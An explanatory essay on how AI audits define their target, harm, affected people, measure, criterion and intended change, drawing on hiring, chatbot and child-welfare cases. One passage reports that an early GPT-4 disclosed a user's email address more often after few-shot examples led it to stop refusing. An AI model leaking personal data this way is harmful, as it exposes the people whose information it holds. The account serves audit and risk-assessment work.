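# How AI audits specify harms, targets and intended changes

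## What an AI audit is and what has to be specified

An AI audit is an independent assessment of a named AI system or organisation against stated expectations, intended to hold someone to account. Regulators, journalists, academics, law firms, consultancies and campaign groups all carry out audits. They examine systems such as hiring software, welfare risk scores, social media recommendation feeds and the general-purpose models behind chatbots.

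In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues used essentially this definition to select 341 academic papers published from 2018 to 2022, which they compared with audit work outside universities. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing AI projects on sustainability and public interest, adopts the definition unchanged.

In this definition, "independent" means that the assessors work separately from the people who engineered the system, though they can be employees of the same company if the separation is real. The target has to be a specific, real-world one, so a paper about a model that researchers trained only as an illustration does not qualify. A stand-in is sometimes acceptable. One audit of Proctorio, a commercial exam-monitoring product, tested OpenCV, the open-source software underneath it. Expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles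 or as tight as the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the most-selected group's rate. Finally, the work has to inform a judgement about a particular technology and those responsible for it. Birhane and colleagues therefore left out many papers on fairness and safety that treated the subject in the abstract.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

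Much of AI auditing descends from research on discrimination. In the 1940s and 1950s, American civic groups had no civil rights statutes to invoke, so they worked with researchers to document local race relations and used the results to persuade, according to Vecchione, Barocas and Levy's *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021). In the 1970s, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large field experiments in which matched testers of different races looked for homes. Researchers on hiring later replaced live testers with equivalent résumés, which they sent to employers under different names before counting the replies. In one well-known study, researchers sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues then proposed applying the method to internet platforms in *Auditing Algorithms* (2014). They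 described five designs: inspecting the code, surveying users, collecting pages automatically, running programs that pose as users, and recruiting people to run the tests by hand.

The housing experiments estimated how common discrimination was, and no single landlord mattered much to the result. An online algorithm audit usually examines one platform, partly because each platform needs its own testing software and partly because one company may hold nearly the whole market (Google's share of search reached 98% in some countries). Sandvig and colleagues compared such audits to investigative reporting or a prosecutor's inquiry, and expected organised corporate opposition. Auditing one platform also helps anyone who wants a remedy. Critics of the later résumé studies complained that they reported "villainy without villains", since many designs could measure discrimination across a labour market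 without identifying one employer who practised it. Vecchione and colleagues point out that an audit of an identifiable system may avoid that problem.

### Benchmarks, impact assessments and internal tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes audits from other activities that produce similar-looking evidence. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. "Assessment" covers both, and an audit is a systematic assessment by a qualified party that gives other people assurance. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a common scoring rule, is an evaluation tool that an auditor may well use. But a benchmark score alone does not commit any company to a standard, and nobody in particular has to act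 on it.

An impact assessment is a structured account of the effects a system may have, often written by the organisation that builds or uses it. Laws that mention an "audit" sometimes mean this kind of self-assessment and sometimes a rigorous review by an independent body with access to the data, as Goodman and Trehu warn in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. They illustrate the risk with the privacy assessments that the US Federal Trade Commission imposes on companies in settlements. An outsider carries out the review, but this is evidently not enough when the standard is the company's own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against several of its services during the same period.

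Brundage and colleagues argue that developers who test their own systems have a limited view of the risks those systems pose to others, and that commercial deadlines pressure safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or sign off early. Under the definition above, an internal check can be an audit only if its purpose is accountability and the team doing it is properly separate from the engineering team.

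Some researchers think this definition is too broad. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take their standard from aerospace, where an audit needs an independent external auditor, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and evidence gathered at the same level as the fault (a fault in the whole aircraft calls for a test of the whole aircraft). They reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI components and systems fit together. Most lacked an independent external auditor and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification, so they judged that the work resembled evaluation more than formal audit. Their sample covers only one specialised type of audit, and nearly two thirds of the documents are proposals that nobody had yet applied. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead uses "audit" only for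 examinations of the technology, and "assurance" for work that also covers the process of building and deploying it. The broad definition has a practical advantage over both because it includes journalists and campaign groups, who have forced changes to real systems even though they rarely work to a certified standard.

### Who audits, and in what order

Birhane and colleagues call an auditor internal if it has a contract with the audit target and external if it does not. A consultancy hired by a software vendor is therefore internal, and so are the "independent auditors" who carry out compulsory audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) follows the more common usage, in which internal auditors are an organisation's own audit team and independent third parties are external, so the same consultancy can count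 as external.

A contract between the auditor and the company affects who sets the audit's scope. HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job applicants, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and defined what ORCAA would evaluate. Hired auditors tend to get access early, often before a product launches, and to see data that outsiders cannot. External auditors choose what to audit and what to publish, but they struggle to get access, and companies can retaliate against them or ignore them.

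Whoever does the work, it tends to pass through four stages, although many audits skip one or more:

- **Harms discovery.** The auditors decide what to look for: which system or organisation, which people, what kind of harm. Reports from affected people may start this off, or the auditors may investigate on their own account.
- **Standards identification.** They state the expectations to which they will hold the target.
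- **Performance analysis.** They examine the system, using anything from statistical tests to interviews and document review.
- **Communication and advocacy.** They take the results to people who can use them, such as the company's managers, a regulator or the public.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) relates these stages to a general model of accountability, in which an actor answers to a forum that can question, judge and sanction it. Performance analysis corresponds roughly to the forum's debate and judgement, and communication to the sanction. An audit that ends with the analysis therefore stops before the actor faces any consequences. Yet most audit tools support the middle stages of the process. Of the 390 tools in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), 184 are for standards and 116 for performance analysis, compared with 43 for harms discovery, 13 for advocacy and two for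 communicating results. These counts are only a rough guide to which stages are neglected, since a reporter can publish a finding without special software.

### Four kinds of audit

The literature also varies in what it studies. Most of the academic work that Birhane and colleagues collected examines a product, a model or an algorithm; one such study looked at comment moderation on YouTube. Data audits examine the datasets that developers use to train or test models. An audit of 80 Million Tiny Images, a large image dataset, led to its complete withdrawal. Ecosystem audits also examine the communities, institutions and working practices around a system. In one, researchers ran workshops with families and front-line workers to learn how child welfare algorithms affected them. The remaining category is commentary on auditing itself, including new methods and critiques such as Goodman and Trehu's.

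These kinds of audit differ in how openly they aim at accountability. The word "accountability" appears in a third of the abstracts for ecosystem audits, 14% of those for product audits and 9% of those for data audits. The first figure is uncertain because the sample held only about 15 ecosystem abstracts. Ecosystem audits also rely more on interviews and workshops, and their methods tend to be more diffuse.

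### The six parts of a specification

Goodman and Trehu reduce the design of an audit to who conducts it, what they examine, why they do it and how. Their main case is the civil rights audit that Facebook, now Meta, commissioned in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups. In their 89-page report of July 2020, the auditors severely criticized the company and called some of its decisions on posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". It was clear who had conducted the audit, but what they examined and how they did so followed no predetermined standard, and no benchmark or mechanism obliged the company to change anything. Facebook's chief operating officer said that the company would not make every change the auditors called for. The audit was mostly about company policy, not algorithms, but an audit of software can fail in the same way.

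None of the four questions directly covers the people harmed, because "who" refers to the auditor. An audit specification, the written statement of what an audit has to establish, therefore needs a finer division into six parts: the target, the harm, the affected people, the measure, the criterion and the intended change.

Suppose a hospital chain receives thousands of applications for nursing-assistant jobs and buys a tool that scores each résumé. Recruiters see only the applicants who score above a cut-off. After some complaints, the chain hires an auditor with a one-line brief: "check the tool for bias". The auditor could meet that brief in an afternoon by comparing the average scores of men and women in the vendor's own test data, or could spend a year examining the chain's entire recruitment process. Either way, nobody would know beforehand how large a gap is too large or who has to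 act on it. A brief that specifies all six parts might read as follows.

| Part | What it settles | The hospital chain's brief |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The specific system, dataset, product or organisation under examination | The current version of the scoring tool, with the cut-off the chain uses, for nursing-assistant vacancies from January to June |
| Harm | The setback to people's interests that the auditor looks for | Qualified applicants lose the chance of an interview because the tool marks down gaps in employment |
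| Affected people | Those on whom the harm falls, whether or not they use the system | Applicants who spent a year or more out of work caring for a child or relative |
| Measure | The observable quantity that stands in for the harm | Among applicants whom two nurse managers judge qualified without seeing the score, the share above the cut-off, with and without such a gap |
| Criterion | The threshold for judging the result | The share for applicants with a gap is at least nine tenths of the share for the others |
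| Intended change | What should happen as a result, and who has to do it | If the tool fails, the head of recruitment suspends it for these jobs within 30 days and has recruiters reread the rejected applications |

The addressee is the head of recruitment, whom the chain expects to act on the findings. Every entry is open to dispute. Nurse managers may have their own prejudices about career breaks, and somebody has to defend the choice of nine tenths. With the one-line brief, the auditor still has to make the same choices, but later and perhaps without telling anyone.

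A full brief also makes it easier to see what is outside the audit's scope. The scope is made up of the components, uses, places, period, harms and people that the audit includes. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics that covered a single product. The auditors thought it was just as important to understand "what we were not auditing". The hospital chain's brief leaves out the job advertisement, the interview and every other job in the hospitals.

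Specific audits are easier to act on, and Birhane and colleagues associate specificity with greater impact, but a narrow audit can miss causes that lie in the structures around a system. Résumé experiments have long had this limitation, and Vecchione and colleagues say they offer a "thin slice" of the hiring process. They cite an analysis of more than 100 studies of racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the analysis found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. The hospital chain's tool could likewise meet its criterion while managers turn down the same applicants in person.

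## Defining the harm

An audit specification states the harm as a claim that certain people are worse off because of a system. Audits often start from something vaguer, such as a complaint or a news story. To turn it into a claim they can test, auditors must specify who is worse off, in what respect, compared with what, through what causal path and over what period.

### From a concern to a testable claim

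Suppose the complaint about the hospital chain's scoring tool was only that "the software is unfair to carers". Some carers worked full time while looking after a relative, so their résumés show no gap. The auditor therefore limits the claim to applicants who spent a year or more out of work. The claim also has to be about the chance of getting an interview, because a missed interview matters more to applicants than a low score they never see.

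It is harder to decide what to compare the tool with. The auditor could choose the recruiters who used to read every résumé, or the same tool altered to ignore employment dates. If the recruiters penalized gaps even more heavily, the tool is an improvement on them, but carers still get fewer interviews than they would if it ignored employment dates.

The auditor also sets out the suspected causal path, in which the tool deducts points for a gap, the applicant falls below the cut-off and no recruiter opens the résumé. But people returning from caring may also have let a certificate lapse, and the tool may be marking them down for that. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends setting out, for each kind of harm, the possible causes, the points where someone could intervene and the evidence that would separate rival explanations. To separate the two explanations here,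 the auditor can score each résumé twice and change only the dates. The period to study depends on the harm, since lost interviews show up within one round of vacancies, while lost earnings could take years to appear and would need a different study.

The claim is now that, between January and June, qualified applicants with a caring gap failed to reach a recruiter but would have reached one if the tool had ignored the gap. This claim could turn out to be false, which was hardly possible with the original complaint.

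This comparison has a formal counterpart. On the most widely accepted philosophical definition, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a statistical measure. They replace "without it" with a stated default action and calculate:

harm = expected value of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U stands for how well off the person is. Because the formula counts only losses, one person's gain cannot cancel another's loss. Their example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but the harm is zero for the first and 0.1 for the second, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

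Survival rates alone cannot show whether a treatment harms some patients while helping others, because no patient both takes the treatment and goes without it. Calculating the harm requires a causal model, or at least assumptions that put an upper bound on it. An audit that reports only averages has the same weakness, because a hiring tool could gain interviews for some carers and lose them for others while barely changing the average. Software auditors have one advantage over doctors, which is that they can run the same résumé through the tool twice, but they still cannot observe how a missed interview would have gone.

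Choosing the default also requires judgement. Richens and colleagues suggest using a placebo as the default when measuring the harm of a medicine, and standard clinical practice when measuring the harm of negligence. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) adds a default level of well-being to the causal model, which may suit cases where people are owed a certain standard of treatment whatever the alternative would have been.

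### Harm, bias, risk and impact

Bias is a property of a model, a dataset or an output, such as lower average scores for one group. It harms nobody while the scores are unused. A tool can also do harm without this kind of bias, by rejecting qualified applicants from every group at the same rate. *AI Harmonics* (2025) defines risk as the probability that a system will err, malfunction or be exploited, multiplied by the expected impact. It reserves "harm" for damage that people, organisations, society or the environment experience.

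"Impact" is easily mistaken for a synonym of "harm". In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), Metcalf, Moss and colleagues studied impact assessments in other fields and concluded that assessors construct impacts as stand-ins for harm, in a form institutions can act on. For example, an environmental assessment of a building project estimates how much the project will add to water pollution, but does not measure the illnesses or inedible crops that may follow. Linking the pollution to those harms takes chemists who know how a toxin moves through groundwater, clinicians who know what it does to the body and psychologists who know how exposed children learn. If the link is wrong, a project can pass its assessment and still hurt people. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that researchers later found to impair children's cognition and behaviour.

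The impacts that an assessment reports can differ greatly from the harm people suffer. In 2018 Facebook commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of a key role in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The consultants followed the international lists of rights and reported an "actual impact" on security, among other rights, because Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that incited violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants' report mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with Facebook's remedies, and left out the refugee crisis.

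In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the child welfare office uses a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate. The model predicts whether someone will refer the child again and whether the office will place the child in foster care. Both are actions by adults and agencies, so the model can miss a child whose injuries nobody reports. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that the model learns from the records of an unfair system and predicts what that system would do next.

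Metcalf and colleagues describe a circularity in all such work, which they call the assessor's regress. Checking that an assessment has found every harm requires an independent list of harms, but the usual way to get that list is to carry out an assessment. They think that neither a regulator nor a company can decide alone what to count, and that experts from several fields and affected communities have to agree on it in front of a body with the power to demand changes. Their argument rests on a few telling cases, so it does not establish how often the impacts that assessments measure differ from the actual harms. Auditors still have to use measures that stand in for harms, but they can write down the harm and the measure separately so that others can question whether the measure validly represents the harm.

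### What taxonomies of harm provide

Auditors who do not know what to look for can start from a taxonomy, an organised list of the ways systems hurt people. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) offers one with five main types, compiled from 172 articles and frameworks, mostly in computing research.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
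| Representational | A system reinforces unjust beliefs about a social group | An image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds opportunities or resources | Advertisers target housing by race, so some people see fewer homes |
| Quality of service | A product works worse for some groups | Speech recognition gets 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
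| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of control | A man uses a car's app to interfere with his former partner's driving |
| Societal | Effects build up across institutions, culture or the environment | Automated trading fails at scale and causes a "flash crash" |

The types of harm overlap, and about 80% of the sources discussed more than one. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) attributes three types to San Diego's face-matching system for police: the system was more likely to flag people with earlier police encounters, it assisted immigration enforcement that separated families, and it had implications for residents' constitutional rights. An audit would need to examine a different group of people and collect different evidence for each. Researchers who count incidents often have to simplify such cases. The coding rules in *Whose Risks Count?* (2026),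 a study of 1,901 AI incidents, allow one entry per incident, for the place where harm first occurred. This makes totals possible, but in a case like San Diego's it would leave out the harms that followed.

Shelby and colleagues warn that a taxonomy can limit which harms its users think to consider. Their own taxonomy reflects academic, mainly Eurocentric work and leaves out much of what community advocates have documented. It also does not explain how to test for harms.

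Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, has tried to fill that gap. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 existing taxonomies and criticize almost all of them for only listing risks. Their own taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories, and draws on the company's audits of more than fifty systems in twelve sectors. Each subcategory is meant to need only one test protocol, so they split any risk that requires two different methods. They also separate a risk from the mechanisms through which it appears. For example, Shelby and colleagues treat poor quality of service and unequal allocation as separate harms, while the Eticas taxonomy treats them as two mechanisms of a single risk, "disparate impact".

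They work through one risk in full, the leakage of personal information, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. In that test, the model received someone's email address in a conversation and was later asked for it. It disclosed the address in 0% of trials when it had seen no examples of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The company's bands convert these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 out of 5. The highest severity determines the grade, an E, because an average would hide how easily the model can be led to stop refusing. Readers can inspect every step, including the 60% threshold for the top severity, which the company describes as a first-pass calibration. The test does not track what happens to the owner of the address, though Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that exposure can itself be the harm.

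Eticas withholds the thresholds for its other risks, along with 38 of the 70 subcategories, which it still considers immature. It has a commercial reason to publish its terms while keeping its thresholds private. Two firms can therefore audit for "disparate impact" under the same definition and reach different grades without a client being able to see why.

### A tightly specified harm: dialect and a shopping chatbot

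Eticas publishes the disparate-impact entry in full and lists quality of service among its mechanisms, but an auditor could not test the entry without adding detail. Working independently of Eticas, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) studied a harm that fits the entry in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. Their choices show how much an auditor has to add to the entry.

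| Question | The taxonomy entry | The dialect audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worse off? | Members of protected groups | Shoppers who write in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian or Singaporean English |
| In what respect? | Worse outcomes, including poorer service | The chatbot answers wrongly, or does not answer because it is unsure |
| Compared with what? | Not stated | The same question in Standard American English |
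| Through what path? | "Degraded performance for some groups" | The chatbot misreads grammar that is normal in the dialect |
| Over what period? | After deployment | One round of questions to the live product |

The audit targeted Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app. Earlier researchers had tested language models for dialect bias by giving them tweets and asking, for instance, what criminal sentence the writer deserved. That can reveal stereotyping, but people don't use a shopping assistant that way. The crowdworkers who translated the tweets into standard English had also made them more formal and less profane, so a model might have been reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

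Harvey and colleagues took questions that Amazon had published as suggestions or examples of what shoppers ask. They converted these into the five dialects with Multi-VALUE, a rule-based tool that applies grammatical features documented by linguists. They then made each version progressively less formal by putting it in lower case, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality. They typed each prompt into the app by hand, cleared the chat history each time, and marked every reply for errors and uncertainty.

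Amazon's chatbot Rufus gave significantly more incorrect answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions, and significantly more unsure answers to those in Indian and Singaporean English. It also often mishandled product questions that omitted the verb "to be", a particular fault that Amazon's engineers could repair. African American and Singaporean English often omit this verb, as in "This jacket machine washable?" When prompts about a specific product included the verb, Rufus answered wrongly 6% of the time (6 of 108). When otherwise identical prompts left it out, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering 69% of the time (25 of 36).

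An imitation of Amazon's chatbot Rufus, built from a public model and a system prompt found online, matched the real chatbot in over 90% of cases on whether an answer expressed uncertainty. It lacked Amazon's product data, so it could not be used to check whether answers were correct.

The prompts came from software, so the audit is direct evidence of worse service for text with certain grammatical features, but only indirect evidence of worse service for people who write that way, since they may write to chatbots differently. Multi-VALUE left many Chicano English prompts identical to the originals, which would hide any disparity, and it garbled some Appalachian prompts so badly that the researchers had to generate them again. The audit also doesn't measure the consequences of a bad answer. A shopper who has to rephrase a question about a jacket loses a few seconds, but the same fault in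 a chatbot for tax or medical advice could do far more harm. Amazon had no duty to respond to the audit.

### Whether the largest disparities matter most

Harvey and colleagues chose which harm to study before they measured anything. Auditors can instead search widely for disparities and investigate the largest. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the size of a disparity is a good guide to whether people think it deserves attention.

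The researchers started from the American Time Use Survey, a government classification of daily activities, and had GPT-5.4 write everyday decisions with two reasonable options. The model then played 20 characters from each group under comparison, defined by race, gender identity or political ideology. The disparity was the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest share choosing a given option. In one case, 25% of the "very conservative" characters filled in the census online, compared with all the characters in the other ideological groups. Screening left 506 cases with a statistically significant gap. The researchers showed 306 of these in pairs to 500 American adults, who made 8,010 choices about which case in a pair should have priority for review.

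Larger gaps received higher priority only for political ideology, where the correlation was modest (0.26). The correlations for race and gender identity were 0.04 and 0.06. The area of life involved, such as health care or shopping, explained 6.4% of the variation in priority. Participants gave more weight to high stakes and to cases in which every character in a group made the same choice, which many of them saw as stereotyping. Because all the cases had already passed a test for a significant gap, the study provides little evidence about how people would rank large gaps against trivial ones.

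The votes are a poor substitute for a definition of harm. Participants who judged the same pair agreed 52.9% of the time, barely more than chance, although the pooled choices did separate 36 high-priority and 34 low-priority cases. In their written explanations, some participants dismissed a disparity because it matched a stereotype they believed. One thought it normal for men to be more "handsoff" with children. Gender identity cases ranked lowest overall. In one near the bottom, all the non-binary characters made their own name tags, while far fewer of the others did.

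The atlas also does not show how common such disparities are. The researchers rewrote scenarios up to three times in search of a gap and did not adjust their significance tests for the repeated attempts. The characters were role-played and their identities were stated, whereas a real assistant may have to infer who its user is.

Most of the cases also lack an explanation of how they would cause anyone a loss. Alexander and colleagues suggest one for a recurring pattern in which Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. An assistant that assumed a Native American user preferred informal contact might text a plumber without requesting a written estimate, leaving the user with no record to rely on in a dispute. An auditor could test whether this happens in a deployed product, regardless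 of the size of the original gap.

### Harms that arise in use

Both of these audits used questions written in advance, with no history between user and system. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, objects that such designs miss harms from systems that remember their users and adapt to them. The argument concerns "experiential" harms, which users can identify themselves and report as distressing. Cha thinks auditors wrongly assume that they can specify these harms outside real interactions, that members of a demographic group agree about them, and that the harms stay the same over time. A user might at first welcome food recommendations from her own culture, then find the same recommendations reductive after learning about microaggressions.

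The point about disagreement has some support in the atlas, where participants gave opposing interpretations of 31 cases. The point about memory is weaker, because researchers can specify a user's history in advance much as they specify a prompt. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) reports ten comparisons declared beforehand, using designs that gave a model a user's full history, a condensed version, a scrambled version or none. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) replayed past conversations to personal assistants and then inspected what the assistants had stored. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% appeared as confirmed information. Tests can therefore measure this failure even though it develops only through interaction.

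*MemAudit* (2026) uses invented users so that the right answers are known, but cautions that these users do not represent all real behaviour, especially in multilingual settings or when preferences change quickly. None of the three tests measures whether anybody felt harmed, so they do not address Cha's point about interpretation.

That point applies only to some harms. Cha sets aside slurs, explicit stereotypes and overt abuse, on which there is broad agreement. A lost interview or a wrong answer about a jacket doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation either. Cha also cites suicide as a severe outcome of prolonged interaction that standard tests may fail to anticipate. This is a good reason to run longer tests, but auditors can classify suicide as a harm without waiting for users' judgments.

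For the ambiguous cases, Cha wants users to be able to flag harm during a conversation, compare their view with other people's and change their minds later. Cha thinks it would be worse for the system to infer what upsets each person, because people far from its defaults would have to correct it more often and reveal more about themselves. But a company that receives the flags can still decide what they mean and whether to act. A specification written before the results are in commits the company to a definition, and lets an auditor repeat the test on the next version of its product or on a competitor's. Cha concedes that a shifting definition makes accountability harder.

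Auditors can combine the two approaches by fixing the procedure and leaving part of the definition of harm open. They could state in advance whom they will ask, how often, and how many similar reports will trigger a review, while letting users describe the harm in their own words. Affected communities can also lead the whole audit, as in the workshops described in *Queering the Audits* (2026).

### Slow and diffuse harms

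Some harms have no specific moment at which a user could flag them. Shelby and colleagues note that societal harms often arise downstream and accumulate without any single incident. Birhane and colleagues doubt that audits can address all such harms, citing the concentration of corporate power and the chilling effect of surveillance, in which people stop reading or saying things because somebody may be watching.

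A chilling effect is difficult to specify because the evidence is what people did not do. Researchers have occasionally measured one. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) recounts that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell immediately and significantly after news of American online surveillance broke in June 2013. The Wikipedia study relied on a sudden, well-publicised event and a public record of what people read before and after it. A camera network that grows street by street over ten years provides neither. The Wikipedia figures also reflect a population's reaction to surveillance in general, so they do not identify a particular product that its operator could repair.

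The system's own data may also be misleading. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), on AI recording in children's emergency care, cites consistent evidence that people in clinical settings behave differently when observed. If doctors and parents speak more guardedly when they know about the recorder, the recordings will not show how they speak otherwise. An auditor would need evidence from unrecorded consultations, but observing those might change them too.

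*The Two Genie Game* (2026) models mathematically how unmeasured harm builds up. It represents the harms that an audit scores and the harms that a community feels as two directions separated by an angle θ. A single decision guided by the audit's score can leave the community worse off than doing nothing, by an amount that is at most proportional to sin θ and is zero when the directions coincide. This limit holds only for one decision. Over a long series, the unscored part of the harm accumulates with each decision. The paper does not estimate θ for any real audit.

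Auditors can still test narrower claims about such systems, for example whether a hospital deletes its recordings as promised. A pass would show that the hospital kept its promise, but would reveal little about what patients had left unsaid. Legislators sometimes define a harm themselves, as they have for catastrophic risk in some laws on frontier developers. For harms such as the chilling effect, Birhane and colleagues expect that advocates will need moral or rights-based arguments alongside audits.

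## Choosing the system to be audited

Once auditors have defined a harm, they must decide which parts of a system to examine. The boundary they draw limits the causes they can find and largely determines who can act on the results. At the hospital chain, carers might lose interviews because of the records the vendor used for training, how the model scores a gap, the cut-off the chain chose, the recruiters' habits or the chain's hiring policy. The table lists these causes from the narrowest boundary to the widest.

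| Boundary | Evidence the auditor needs | Who can act on a finding | What the auditor cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The résumés and past decisions that the vendor used for training | The vendor | How the finished model scores anyone |
| Model | Scores for pairs of résumés that differ only in the gap | The vendor | The chain's cut-off and how many applicants it affects |
| Product | The installed tool, its settings and the real applications | The vendor and the head of recruitment | What recruiters do with the applicants who pass |
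| Deployment | Recruiters' decisions with and without the tool, and interviews with them | The head of recruitment | Why the job has its requirements, and who never applied |
| Institutions | Hiring policy, the contract with the vendor, staffing budgets | The chain's board, regulators, legislators | Which fault rejected a particular applicant |

### Data and models

Training data can suggest where a fault comes from. If the chain's recruiters rarely interviewed people with career breaks, a model that learned from their decisions may give low scores to résumés with gaps. But developers can build many different models from the same data, as Cen and Alur (2024) explain in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, so the data alone rarely shows how a system behaves.

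Access to the training procedure has the same limitation, although it can expose a questionable choice. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the procedure might have made the company justify the weighting or drop it. They still think a meaningful audit requires at least "black-box" access, which lets an auditor submit inputs to the finished model and observe the outputs.

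Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) used this kind of access in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They took 2,484 anonymous public résumés and made 12 versions of each, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Five language models, playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior HR expert, estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Every model in both roles gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The models suggested managerial jobs only slightly more often for men, so an audit of job suggestions alone would have judged the same models less harshly.

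The male and female versions also used different adjectives, such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect of their own, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap. No employer was using these estimates to set pay, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone lost money.

Most published measures assess the model or something close to it. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of whether AI systems follow ethical principles, drawn from 257 computing papers. Of these measures, 57.3% target the model. Davis and colleagues, citing the same research, put the share that covers the full system at 3%. Most of the full-system measures concern sustainability, such as total energy use, so very few could detect unfair hiring. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers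 had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. Their database searches ended in August 2023, so the balance may have shifted since.

### The product

A product adds software and settings to a model. A hiring product might sort résumés by type of job, pass each group to a different algorithm and compare each résumé's score with a threshold. Any of these steps can cause the product to reject a good applicant.

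Suppose the hospital chain's tool deducts five points for a gap in employment. With a cut-off of 60, this changes the outcome only for carers who would otherwise have scored between 60 and 64. If there are few of them, few carers lose interviews because of the fault. If the chain raises the cut-off to 80 and many carers would have scored between 80 and 84, far more lose interviews. A model-level test would give the same result in both cases. The vendor can remove the deduction, but the chain controls the cut-off, so both need to receive the finding.

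Auditors do not always distinguish the model from the product. Davis and colleagues describe an audit whose auditors claimed to cover systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but reported only model-level figures such as sensitivity, the share of cancers a model detects.

### The people who use the score

An accurate audit of a product can still mislead if people don't use it as the auditors assumed. In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed a risk score that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission was preparing for judges. The score estimated whether a defendant would be convicted again. For defendants at low or high risk, the tool advised judges to seek more information, typically a pre-sentence report. The researchers tested its validity, accuracy and fairness. They also projected that the rate at which judges ordered reports would vary less between counties, assuming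 judges always followed the advice.

Courts began using the tool in July 2020. Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges for *Ghosting the Machine* and found that almost all of them ignored it. Two consulted it regularly, but neither could recall it affecting a decision to order a report. Several did not know where the advice appeared on their forms, and one phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the county had the tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, but those who did probably knew more about risk scores than most judges. The commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. The 2019 audit could therefore have been right about the score's accuracy but wrong about its effects.

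Child welfare workers in Allegheny County used the risk score but also corrected for it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed reports from 2016 to 2018. If the county had simply investigated every child with a high score, it would have investigated 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children. Workers who saw the scores actually investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, which reduced the gap from 20 percentage points to 9. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole report and allowed for the score's limitations.

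The county then supplied a corrected dataset, and Stapleton and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022). They found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points, so the main result held. But the score alone, which had appeared 4.5 points more accurate than workers with the score, now appeared 2 points less accurate. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

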